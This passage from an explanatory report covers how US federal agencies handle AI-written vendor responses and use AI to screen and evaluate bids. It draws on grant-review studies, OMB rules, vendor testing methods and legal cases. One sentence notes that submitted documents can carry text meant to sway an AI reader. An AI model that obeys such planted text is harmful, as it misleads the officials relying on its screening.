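| Capable firms lost | about 15 | about 16 | 16 |
| Capable firms left | about 5 | about 4 | 4 |
| Capable firms' share of what is left | 4% | 4% | 4% |

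With 1% false positives, the agency cuts its reading from 125 hours to about 30 but loses three-quarters of the capable firms. Picking 119 responses at random would do equally well, keeping about five capable firms on average. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% unfairly excludes nine more vendors that wrote their own responses, but it barely changes how many capable firms the agency loses. With a perfect detector, the agency loses slightly more of them, because the detector flags every capable firm that used AI.

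As with disclosure, capable and unsuitable firms use AI equally often here, so knowing whether AI wrote a response doesn't help the agency identify the firms that can do the work.

In reality, AI use and ability may be related. Suppose only five of the 20 capable firms had used AI, with the total still at 400. The 119 unflagged responses would then include about 15 capable firms, or 13%, and it would make sense to read those responses first. An agency that rejected the rest would still lose about five capable firms.

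The evidence is mixed on which case is more realistic. The European Commission study described earlier found that less innovative companies relied more on language models. But *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), which examined research proposals from two large US universities, found no significant link between AI use and success at the National Science Foundation. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use. These university findings may not apply to software vendors, and they measure who won funding rather than how well the work was done.

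Authorship matters when an agency is judging the writing itself or someone's personal experience. Universities have used admissions essays to assess applicants' own writing and motivation, and the programme that Isley and colleagues studied explicitly banned AI. A federal agency hiring people to write safety leaflets might also care who wrote their samples, although an AI-assisted sample might be a fair test if they would use AI on the job.

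Accounts of past projects are another such case. One of the Commerce Department's sample clauses requires staff with direct knowledge of the work to write these accounts without AI. An engineer who ran a bridge-inspection project knows what went wrong, but a chatbot can only produce something plausible unless she gives it her notes. With her notes, its account may be accurate, though a detector will probably still flag it. The flag would be a reason to ask her about the project rather than reject the proposal.

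## Reading and sorting responses with AI

Some agencies are turning to AI to read responses. US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, announced this in a 2026 solicitation for a contract that allows repeated orders. A clause in the solicitation allows the command to use AI to summarise proposals, check whether they comply with the solicitation, and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Government staff will make every final judgement and choose the winner. The Department of Commerce includes the clause in its collection of samples.

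The command also promised that the tool would be "an output-only system" and that it would not save the tool's reports. It did not define "output-only", which presumably means that the tool produces a report and keeps nothing. It said no proposal data would go to outside systems "without appropriate safeguards and authorizations", so the command could still use a commercial model on a company's servers if it trusted the company's security. The clause doesn't name the tool, say whether every proposal will go through it, or commit evaluators to reading the proposals as well as the summaries.

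Deleting the reports reduces the risk of leaking vendors' trade secrets, but it also destroys the record of what the evaluators saw. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, asks how a losing vendor could challenge the tool's mistakes without that record. It adds that when an agency weighs quality against price, strengths and weaknesses are "essentially the entire basis for award". This objection is stronger for summaries than for compliance checks. An evaluator can quickly confirm that a price form is missing, but an evaluator who reads only a summary will make the final judgement without considering any strength it omits.

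Some civilian agencies have similar tools. According to the National Law Review, GSA developed one called CALI that checks proposals for correct format, valid forms, required legal statements and compliance with the solicitation. The Department of Homeland Security tested another that looks for companies able to do a particular job. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA’s To-Do List by December* (2025), Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's buying arm, said GSA wanted such tools so that one contracting officer could "deal with a much bigger load".

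### Sorting the responses to an RFI

An agency has the most freedom with an RFI because it does not have to evaluate each vendor. It can let software merge, rank and set aside responses, as long as officials check what they might be missing.

The agency first needs a tool that it can trust with vendors' confidential documents. Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), contracts for such tools must permanently bar the supplier from training commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. That data presumably includes responses that officials upload. An agency can also run a model on its own computers, which Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, expect research funders to require. However, models small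 enough to run this way are usually weaker.

For the invented bridge-inspection RFI, the work might then go as follows:

1. Convert every file to text and send any that the software can't read to an official. A blurry scan may come from a capable firm.
2. Find duplicates and keep one copy of each, with a list of all the firms that sent it. Two resellers of the same product are still two possible suppliers.
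3. Have the model fill in a table with one row per response and one column per question. For each answer, it should copy the vendor's exact words and give the page number, or enter "not found".
4. Compare the answers with the requirements in the notice, such as a customer with at least 200 bridges. The model should mark each requirement as met, not met or unclear, and officials should look at the unclear ones.
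5. Group responses that offer the same product or approach, so that one official can read them together.
6. Have officials read the responses that pass, along with a random sample of those that don't.

The exact quotations in the third step are useful because ordinary software can check whether the words appear on the page. This catches an invented customer reference without taking staff time. It doesn't catch an answer that the model overlooked, or a quotation that means something different in context.

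A public programme in Portugal has used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes about 80,000 claims from residents who wanted money back for energy-saving home improvements. Each claim came with about 11 documents. GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice amount, and software compared them with the claim form. If they matched, the reviewer could move on; otherwise, the system flagged the claim for a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in formats the system couldn't process, so reviewers handled those themselves.

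In a test on 200 claims, 88% of the outputs were accurate, and most errors were minor or easy to spot. Reviewers became about 20% more productive. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The model cost about nine euro cents per claim, so even at ten times that cost per response, 500 RFI responses would cost about €450.

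The productivity gain was modest because reviewers still had a lot of work to do. An agency could save more by not reading most responses, but its mistakes would be harder to notice than a wrong invoice amount.

### How many capable firms a screen loses

Suppose the invented agency's screen keeps 90% of the capable firms and removes 80% of the others. It keeps 18 of the 20 capable firms and 96 of the other 480, which leaves 114 responses to read. At 15 minutes each, reading them takes 28.5 hours instead of 125. Capable firms wrote 16% of the remaining responses, compared with 4% of the original 500. The screen discards the other 386 responses, including two from capable firms.

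The agency doesn't know that it has discarded two responses from capable firms. Officials can estimate the loss by reading a random sample of the discarded responses and scaling up the result. If one response in a sample of 50 comes from a capable firm, the best estimate for the whole pile is about eight, because the pile is nearly eight times as large as the sample. The true number could be anywhere from one to more than 30.

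If the pile contains only two capable firms, a random sample of 50 has about a 24% chance of including at least one. If it contained 21, the sample would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Finding none after 12.5 hours of extra reading can therefore rule out a disastrous screen but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Reading 150 would take 37.5 hours and, if officials found no capable firms, would rule out there being more than about six in the pile. Even then, the total of 66 hours is about half the time needed to read everything.

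The agency can also test the screen on firms it already knows. Suppose it identified eight vendors in earlier market research and all of them reply. A screen that keeps 90% of capable firms would keep all eight 43% of the time, so losing one is not a cause for concern. A screen that keeps only 46% would almost never keep all eight. But these are probably established firms with detailed answers, and the screen may do worse on a start-up that explains its product badly.

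The 46% figure comes from *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026), which compared two automated screens on 959 proposals to an Indian national research programme. A committee had already chosen 323 of the proposals for expert review. A language model that read each proposal's objectives kept only 148 of these (46%), while a simple program that looked for keywords chosen by people who knew the field kept 255. The table applies both screens' error rates to the invented RFI.

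| Invented example | No screen | Assumed screen | Keyword screen's rates | Language model's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to read | 500 | 114 | about 103 | about 82 |
| Hours to read them | 125 | 28.5 | about 26 | about 20 |
| Capable firms kept | 20 | 18 | about 16 | about 9 |
| Capable firms lost | 0 | 2 | about 4 | about 11 |

The language model in the Indian study would save the agency six hours compared with the keyword program but lose seven additional capable firms. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that a screen should mainly avoid losing good proposals, since later reviewers can reject a bad proposal but never see one the screen has discarded.

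The study is weaker evidence about language models in general. The researchers did not set out to compare models, and they added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. A different prompt might have kept many more proposals. But an agency that writes its own prompt could easily make the same mistake, and it would not find out unless it checked a sample of the discarded proposals.

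The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" screens research grant proposals more carefully. According to Sandström and Thelwall, it uses language models to pick out the lowest-scoring proposals, and two human experts then quickly review each one. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak. This saves less time than rejecting the proposals unread, but no proposal is rejected because of a model's error alone.

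### Proposals need a different procedure

An agency that has issued an RFP can't review only a sample of the discarded proposals, because it owes each offeror an evaluation on the stated factors. It could lawfully use AI to organise the proposals, but not let a low AI score replace that evaluation.

Checking compliance with mandatory requirements is the most promising use of AI. Suppose the invented RFP requires each proposal to name a customer with at least 200 bridges, and 200 of the 500 proposals don't. The model flags those 200, and an official spends ten minutes on each confirming the omission and recording the reason, which takes about 33 hours in total. The other 300 proposals still need 12 hours of staff time each, so the whole review takes roughly 3,630 hours instead of 6,000.

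In this arrangement, the official catches the error if the model misses a customer named on page 40 of a proposal. If the model wrongly reports that a proposal names a customer, the evaluators waste up to 12 hours on that proposal but treat nobody unfairly. The agency should run the same checks with the same instructions on every proposal, and should not use a model's assessment of quality to decide which ones get a careful reading.

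The saving is smaller than for the RFI, and most of it comes from having a clear mandatory requirement. An agency with vague requirements would gain little from the tool, because the model would mark most answers as unclear.

### What AI evaluators miss

Nobody seems to have published a count of the details that AI invents or leaves out when it summarises federal proposals. Studies of grants give some idea of how well models assess long applications.

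Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted 42 kinds of flaws, such as inflated budgets, impossible timetables and missing key staff, in six real applications to a British research funder or in the funder's call. A model reviewing the altered versions criticised the planted flaw only 21% of the time.

The model did best when it read the proposal in sections instead of all at once. Having it play five experts and combine their opinions cost more and helped no more than a single reading. Reading in sections also gave steadier scores. About half of the variation in those scores reflected real differences between versions, compared with 14% for a single reading. With the other methods, a second run on the same proposal could easily produce a different score.

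Even when reading section by section, the model fully identified only about 11% of the flaws planted in the evidence of the team's competence. It almost never flagged text that the researchers had made less clear, and it never flagged abbreviations whose explanations they had removed. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models fill such gaps from context. This helps when a model is answering a question, but an evaluator may need to know that a vendor never explained how its product would work.

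AI scores are also a weak guide to expert opinion. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores for 2,267 British grant applications from 2023 with the original reviewers' scores. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. An official who used that model to choose the better of two applications would match the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

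Human reviewers did not agree much with one another either. The correlation between two reviewers averaged 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. The gap was much wider for members of the final panels, whose correlation was 0.38 with one another and 0.14 with the model. A model may therefore be only slightly worse than one hurried outside reviewer, but it is a poor substitute for a panel.

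Both British studies used models small enough to run on a secure local system, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Thelwall and colleagues also gave their models only two sections of each application. A current commercial model would probably do better at both tasks, though no model can agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves. The results are more relevant to an agency that can use only small local models for security reasons.

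### Preferences for machine-written text and for particular wording

A language model used to sort responses could favour the AI-generated ones that increased the volume. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models compare résumés the models had written with equivalent ones by people. The models consistently chose their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality, and the bias was stronger in larger models.

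An agency may still have this problem if it uses a different model from the one most vendors use. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a new analysis of data from an earlier study, found that models tended to prefer machine-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. The two studies differ on whether a model favours itself over other models, but in both, the human writer is at a disadvantage.

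In the earlier invented example, four of the 20 capable firms wrote their responses without AI. A model that rated all 500 responses for overall quality might rank those four below responses that read more smoothly but said less. This would be less likely if the model only copied out customers, prices and page numbers, because those details don't depend on how well a response is written.

Details that shouldn't matter can also change a model's judgement. *Relative Bias* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI judgements changed when a text was reworded or reformatted, or when the options were reordered. The same model may give different answers to the same question. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores can influence a model that is given them, so an official who pastes in a colleague's rating won't get an independent second opinion.

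An agency can reduce these problems by giving the model one response at a time, hiding previous scores and running each check more than once. If two runs give different answers about whether a vendor has a product, an official should check. Averaging repeated runs helps less with quality scores. In Thelwall and colleagues' study, going from five runs to ten raised the best model's correlation with reviewers' scores only from 0.24 to 0.26.

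Documents can also contain text meant to sway an AI reader, which is another reason for people to check the results against the original.

### The White House rules on "high-impact" AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, safety or access to critical government resources. It can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

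An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI. It must also train the people who operate the tool, monitor its performance, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected a way to appeal. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can waive individual requirements. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

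Few agencies appear to apply these rules to bids. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) examined civilian agencies' public lists of AI uses and found more than 50 uses of generative AI or related technology in procurement or administration. Agencies had labelled only one as high-impact, and it concerned claims and financial decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs. One of the others helps the Department of Health and Human Services draft technical evaluation documents.

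Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests, says there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact. Without that label, agencies can skip the required testing and training, and vendors are less likely to learn that AI affected the result. In early 2026, a protester in the Salient CRGT case dropped a claim that AI had replaced the evaluators, apparently for lack of evidence. Timm is a partner at Burr & Forman, so the two main critiques described here come from the same firm.

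The count of 50 includes administrative tools that may never be used on a bid, and it could miss some tools that are. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so an ordinary chatbot that evaluators use on proposals might not have its own entry.

Timm also wrongly treats the Defense Department as exempt from the requirements. OMB exempts it only from listing individual uses. Special Operations Command would have to follow the high-impact rules if its tool met the definition of high-impact AI and was not part of a national security system.

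Agencies usually reply that their AI is not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies labelled 12% of about 3,600 uses as high-impact. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, even though OMB presumes that uses in those categories are. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the list, said many agencies relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

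OMB does not list bid evaluation among the categories it presumes to be high-impact, though it says the list is not exhaustive. It is also debatable whether losing a contract affects any of the interests in the definition, so Timm's "no doubt" is too strong. The strength of the agencies' reply that AI is not the principal basis depends on what the tool does. They have a good argument if officials check every missing item in a compliance table against the proposal, but a much weaker one if a screen discards 386 responses that nobody reads.

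The invented agency could follow most of the rules without settling the argument. It could test the screen on an old notice, have someone from another office review the results, and monitor the screen by sampling the responses it discarded, all of which a careful agency would want to do anyway.

### How much human review can do

How well people can make the final judgement depends on the time and attention they have. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who spoke about staff shortages, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". According to Will, he would let AI agents work without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had strong risk management. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people involved.

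Agencies have less choice about how they use AI when they award contracts. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, note that the FAR reserves award decisions for government officials, and that the official who chooses the winner must make an independent assessment. But they warn that people under time pressure may defer to the AI. If AI both drafts and assesses the proposals, an official who merely approves the result adds little judgement of their own.

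Some evidence of this comes from Portugal, where Marques and colleagues also built a tool that summarised companies' applications of more than 50 pages for help with expanding abroad. For 50 old applications that reviewers had summarised without AI, the similarity between their summaries and the AI's averaged 0.77, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. For 11 new applications, when reviewers had the tool, the similarity was 0.99.

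Marques and colleagues welcome the change as a sign of more standardised evaluations, but it probably also means that reviewers kept the AI's text almost unchanged. The summaries may have been excellent, but a similarity score can't show whether the reviewers checked them. Some reviewers of the home-improvement claims instead lost confidence in the tool after seeing minor errors, which cancels any time it could have saved.

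An agency can measure how closely its evaluators check the AI's work. Before a real evaluation, it could put ten wrong entries into a practice compliance table and count how many the evaluators correct. If they find only three, most errors will get through despite human review. Evaluators could also list each proposal's strengths and weaknesses themselves before opening the AI's list, using it only to find what they missed. This saves no reading time, so it suits the final few proposals better than a full set of 500.

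## Testing whether a vendor can do what it has written

In a 2026 RFI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked software companies how it should choose between vendors that all write well. According to Wilkinson, ICE wrote that generative AI had made it easier to produce "highly polished, technically accurate written proposals". It wanted evaluation methods that would separate "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from "purely generative AI responses". If the proposals are technically accurate, as ICE wrote, reviewers can't identify a weak vendor by its factual mistakes, because a company that has never built a secure AI platform can use a chatbot to correctly explain how to build one.

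FedScoop's link to the RFI mentions an "agentic software factory", presumably a system in which AI agents do much of the programming, and a platform called STELLA. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, describes STELLA as a place where ICE's developers can build, test and run AI applications inside the agency's secure cloud. ICE had expected a first release that summer, but said in September that it was still deciding on the design and models. If the RFI was for this platform, ICE needed a vendor whose code would run in that cloud and pass its security scans, which a vendor can promise in a written proposal but can't demonstrate there.

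As of early December 2026, ICE does not seem to have published the answers or awarded a contract. A good idea for a test is useful even if a vendor got it by pasting ICE's question into a chatbot. Vendors' incentives are a bigger problem, because each vendor has a reason to recommend a test it would pass. A large contractor might suggest a formal presentation, while a start-up might prefer a coding task.

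### Interviews

Suppose three officials from the invented agency interview each bridge-inspection vendor by video for 30 minutes. They ask every vendor the same main questions, then follow up on its written response. "How would you handle poor-quality bridge data?" is a weak question because a chatbot can answer it well. A better one is "What went wrong in your first three months with the county highway department, and what did you change?" An official can then phone the county and ask the same thing. An engineer who worked on the project will remember what happened, but someone making up an answer would have to guess what the county will say.

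A vendor can cheat in a remote interview by using software that transcribes each question and displays a suggested answer within seconds. Officials can ask the vendor to share its screen, open the product and show the feature it has just described. They shouldn't try to detect cheating from pauses or eye movements, since nervous people and those speaking a second language pause too. A vendor might also send a persuasive consultant, so officials should ask to speak to someone who would work on the contract.

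The Department of Commerce's sample clause covers only vendors suspected of using AI, but the agency should interview every finalist.

An interview might take four hours of a small firm's staff time, which would cost $400 at the earlier rate of $100 an hour. This is a small part of the cost of a full proposal, although the firm may have to take its only engineer off other work. Some good engineers interview badly, so officials should score the content of the answers rather than how confidently the vendor gives them.

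### Oral presentations

In an oral presentation, a vendor's team explains how it would do the work, usually with slides, and then answers questions. The FAR has long let agencies use presentations in place of parts of a written proposal.

A chatbot can write the script for an oral presentation as easily as it can write a proposal, so officials learn little from the prepared part. They learn more by setting a problem on the day. The invented agency could tell each team that a flood has damaged 40 bridges, give it 20 minutes to prepare, and ask which bridges it would inspect first and why. The agency should require the proposed project manager and lead engineer to do most of the talking, or it may judge a professional presenter instead.

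Large contractors have people who coach teams for presentations. A small firm that spends 30 hours on slides and rehearsals pays $3,000, plus travel if the agency wants to meet in person. The agency would reduce the large contractors' advantage by setting one problem on the day of the presentation and limiting the slides to five.

### Live demonstrations and the Telesto case

An hour before a live demonstration, the invented agency could send each finalist the same 50 old bridge records. A few would contain deliberate faults, such as a missing inspection date or the same bridge entered twice. The vendor would import the records and produce an inspection schedule. An official would then change one bridge's condition from "good" to "poor" and check that the schedule changed too, which it would not do in a recording or a set of mocked-up screens.

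A vendor without a product might use an AI coding tool to build one between the invitation and the demonstration. If the product handles all 50 records correctly, the vendor has shown some real ability, but no bridge owner has relied on its software for a year. The agency would therefore still need to check the vendor's record or run a longer trial.

Even a large buyer that runs several rounds of testing can face a dispute over whether a demonstration was real. Judge Hertling (2025) considered such a dispute at the Court of Federal Claims in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States*. In November 2022, the Army invited companies to build prototypes of a system that would combine five of its business systems. It used "other transaction" authority, which lets the Defense Department commission prototypes outside the usual FAR process.

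The Army planned seven steps and eliminated companies along the way. It chose four companies based on short papers and their experience, then had them give presentations and demonstrate their technology. Three went on to negotiate terms and give a second demonstration. Telesto and Accenture advanced to the third demonstration, and only Accenture reached the final step.

Telesto alleged that Accenture had faked part of the second demonstration. The Army's existing systems used software from SAP, and Telesto claimed that Accenture had made its prototype's user interface look connected to the SAP core when it was not. Telesto said the information came from a former employee of a company that had worked with Accenture.

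Telesto lost. The judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction over complaints about how the Army had evaluated the prototypes. The judge added that Telesto would have failed even if the court had jurisdiction, because the record showed no errors in the disputed evaluations that had harmed its chances, and the Army's final choice was rational. The ruling does not establish that Accenture faked anything, because the judge repeated that allegation only as background and relied on the Army's record for the facts.

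Telesto said it had told the Army about the allegation at some point, but the record contained neither its report nor any response. An official who receives such a tip should write it down and repeat the disputed part of the demonstration. For a claim like Telesto's, the official could change a stock count on the vendor's screen, then look up the same item directly in SAP.

The Army's ratings also show that scoring a demonstration takes a lot of judgement. After the second round, evaluators rated both companies' oral presentations "good", but they rated Accenture's technical demonstration "good" and Telesto's "acceptable". In the next round, they rated three technical demonstrations. Accenture scored higher on one, Telesto scored higher on another, and the two companies tied on the third.

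Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026) quotes Zach Prince, a government contracts lawyer, on the need to distinguish problems with an agency's evaluation from a bidder's "material misrepresentation". Telesto's complaint alleged both, accusing Accenture of deception and the Army of failing to notice. A careful evaluation can still be based on a lie, so officials should record what they checked themselves separately from what they accepted on the vendor's word.

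A small firm might spend 40 hours preparing a demonstration, at a cost of $4,000. The agency can keep this cost down by asking vendors to show standard features on a small set of records. If it asks for custom features, the demonstration mostly measures which vendors can afford to build them for free.

### Timed tasks and paid trials

A timed task tests whether the vendor's staff can solve a problem they haven't seen before. For example, ICE could give each finalist a test copy of its cloud environment and four hours to build a small application that answers questions from 20 documents. Officials would check whether the answers were right, the code passed the security scan and the application logged its use.

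Finalists should normally be free to use AI for such a task. A vendor that will write code with AI after winning should show how well it does so, and a ban would again put honest vendors at a disadvantage. Having an outside expert do the work is a more serious way to cheat, so an official should watch and ask the proposed staff to explain their choices. If vendors take the test on different days, the agency needs different documents of similar difficulty, because the first vendor may tell others what to expect.

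Having two employees spend four hours on the task costs the firm $800, less than a polished demonstration. New firms can do well on it without past customers. But it doesn't show whether the vendor will answer the agency's calls in six months, and a good product may do badly if the agency's test environment is hard to use.

In a paid trial, the agency gives two or three finalists small contracts and uses their products on real work. The invented agency might pay two vendors $25,000 each and use their software for eight weeks to plan inspections of 200 bridges. Its inspectors would find out whether the software loses records, how long support takes to reply and whether anyone wants to use it.

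Vendors can still influence the result by assigning their best people to the trial and replacing them afterwards, or by having staff quietly correct the software's mistakes. The agency should ask who will do the work after the trial and check the software's logs as well as its output.

The fee matters a great deal to a small firm. A large company can treat an unpaid trial as a marketing expense, while eight weeks of free work could put a five-person company out of business. Even a paid trial can be a poor deal if the firm must first spend months getting security approval. The agency could spare the firm some of that work by running the trial on old, non-sensitive records.

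### Past contracts, named staff and documents

The easiest way to test a claim is often to ask someone other than the vendor. If a response names a county as a customer, an official can look up the county's phone number independently and call its bridge office. Calling the number given in the response is riskier, because a dishonest vendor could have a friend answer. The official might ask how many bridges the county manages with the product, when it started, what has gone wrong and whether the proposed lead engineer worked on the project.

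Vendors choose satisfied customers as references. For federal work, the official can pick another contract from public records and look at the government's ratings of the vendor's performance. For other work, the official can ask the reference whether it knows of anyone else using the product. A new firm may have no customers to call, so the agency could offer it the timed task instead.

An official can directly contact an engineer named in a proposal to confirm that she has agreed to do the job. Inviting her to the interview also makes it harder for the firm to submit an impressive CV from someone who won't do the work. These checks require almost no effort from an honest firm, although its customers may tire of them if many agencies call.

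Documents need similar checks, as a recent payment dispute shows. The Department of Veterans Affairs had terminated a contract with a company called Venergy, and the dispute went to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears cases between civilian agencies and their contractors. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that the board found Venergy may have used the chatbot Grok to alter financial documents during discovery, when each side hands over evidence.

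The board concluded that if the department had not noticed the changes, the department would have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million. Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026) reports that the board punished Venergy by dismissing its claim for money, and that providing accurate documents later did not undo the misconduct. The board let Venergy continue to challenge the termination and let the department pursue its own $1.8 million claim, because the altered documents concerned neither.

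This dispute was over an existing contract, not a bid, and the board said only that Grok "may" have been used, so the case doesn't show how often vendors use AI to forge documents in proposals. A legal expert quoted by Washington Technology called the government "fully unprepared" for AI-driven procurement fraud, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one case. The board was already examining parties' use of AI in 2025 and considered the technology ripe for abuse, according to PubKGroup's *Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Releases Its Annual Report*.

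Forging a financial statement takes less skill now than it did before chatbots. An agency that relies on a bank letter or an audit report should confirm it with the bank or the auditor. Agencies have time to do this for a handful of finalists, but not for 500 vendors.

### Narrow the field first

A 30-minute interview with three evaluators takes 1.5 hours of staff time. Interviewing all 500 vendors in the invented example would take 750 hours, six times as long as skimming their responses. Interviewing the 114 left after the AI screen would take 171 hours, and interviewing 20 finalists would take 30. (These 20 are the most promising firms the officials can find, so they will probably include some of the wrong ones.)

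The table compares the tests, using invented figures for the staff time and the vendor's costs. The staff hours include scoring.

| Invented example | Staff hours per vendor | 114 vendors | 20 vendors | 5 vendors | Cost to each vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to two customers | 0.5 | 57 | 10 | 2.5 | almost nothing |
| Interview | 1.5 | 171 | 30 | 7.5 | $400 |
| Oral presentation | 4.5 | 513 | 90 | 22.5 | $3,000 |
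| Timed task | 7 | 798 | 140 | 35 | $800 |
| Live demonstration | 9 | 1,026 | 180 | 45 | $4,000 |
| Paid trial | 80 | 9,120 | 1,600 | 400 | mostly covered by the fee |

Calling customers of all 114 vendors, interviewing 20 of the vendors and watching demonstrations from five takes the agency 132 hours, compared with 1,254 hours to do all three for every vendor. The agency could then run paid trials with the best two vendors, which would take another 160 hours.

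Honest vendors also have a reason to want fewer competitors at the expensive stages. If a contract is worth $200,000 to the winner, the average vendor's chance of winning is worth about $1,750 when 114 compete, which is less than the $4,000 cost of a demonstration. When five compete, it is worth $40,000. An agency that asked all 114 for a demonstration would probably lose some good firms, and the vendors could together spend $456,000 competing for that $200,000.

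ICE planned to work in roughly this order for another purchase. In January 2026 it published an RFI about location data from phone apps and websites, and according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, ICE said it would select several respondents for a live demonstration. The invented agency could hold demonstrations at the RFI stage too, or save them for the RFP. If it used the down-select described earlier, interviewing the 30 remaining firms would take 45 hours.

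Calling vendors' customers could eliminate every new firm before it could show its product. The agency might therefore reserve four of the 20 interviews for firms that have no customers but sent a working trial version. That would leave four fewer interviews for established vendors, some of which might be better than the new firms.

Announcing the tests in the original notice could also reduce the number of responses. A firm with no product has little chance of passing a demonstration on unfamiliar records, so it might not bother to send even a chatbot response that costs $50. The effect would be weaker if vendors expected the agency to cancel the demonstrations when it got busy.

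### Whether tests predict performance

There seems to be no published study of whether demonstrations or written proposals better predict how well federal vendors perform. Such a study would be hard to do because an agency sees how the winner performs but not how the losers would have performed. In the Telesto case, for example, even if Accenture's system works perfectly, the Army won't know whether Telesto's would have worked better.

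The best indirect evidence comes from research on hiring. A 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues estimated how strongly different selection methods correlate with later job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and is scored the same way. It was 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. By a standard conversion, an employer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one about 64% of the time with a structured interview, 61% with a work sample and 56% with an unstructured interview.

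These figures support asking every finalist the same questions and suggest that no single test should decide a large purchase. But they concern individual employees, and a company can change its staff after it wins. The review also didn't compare these methods with written proposals. Galdin and Silbert's study of freelancers examined written pitches but didn't test demonstrations as a replacement.

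Agencies could collect better evidence from paid trials, in which at least two vendors do the same real work. An agency could score each finalist's proposal, interview and demonstration separately, then check which scores best predicted the trial results. One purchase with two finalists would show very little, but several dozen purchases might show whether a $4,000 demonstration is more informative than a $400 interview.

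## Keeping the decision defensible when it is challenged

A vendor that loses after these tests may file a bid protest, and the agency must then defend its decision mostly from its own files. In two recent disputes over large contracts, vendors have publicly accused agencies of misusing AI. Neither vendor has won so far, but in one dispute the Army admitted that a criticism of the losing vendor was wrong, and that vendor has taken the case to court.

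### How a bid protest works

A protester must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (August 2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a company hoping only to supply software to the winner could not sue. After an award, a protester normally must also show that it would be in line to win if its complaint succeeded. Most of the 480 unsuitable firms in the invented example would fail that test, but any of them could still file, and a government lawyer would have to respond.

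Vendors can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. Protesting to the agency is cheapest, and the contracting officer or a more senior official decides. GAO, which works for Congress, normally decides within 100 days, and a protest filed soon enough after the award usually stops work on the contract until GAO decides. GAO can only recommend a remedy, though agencies nearly always accept it. A judge at the Court of Federal Claims can order the agency to evaluate the proposals again, but filing there doesn't automatically stop work. A firm that loses at GAO can still file a new protest at the court.

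A vendor that objects to the terms of an RFP, such as a ban on AI writing or a clause that lets the agency evaluate proposals with AI, generally has to protest before proposals are due rather than wait to see whether it wins.

GAO reviews whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria and the law, a test it described in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the White Sands case discussed below. It does not choose the winner itself, and a vendor's disagreement with the agency's judgement is not enough for a protest to succeed. The protester must also show "competitive prejudice", meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning the contract without the agency's error.

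The court applies a similar test, which decides many cases. In *Judge Says Bid Protester Had No Shot At $128M DOE Award*, Lyskawa (2025) reports that the Energy Department made an evaluation error in a $128.9 million purchase, but the judge found that the protester would have lost anyway. Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*, by contrast, describes a protester that had more than an insubstantial chance of an award, so the Air Force had to redo its price analysis.

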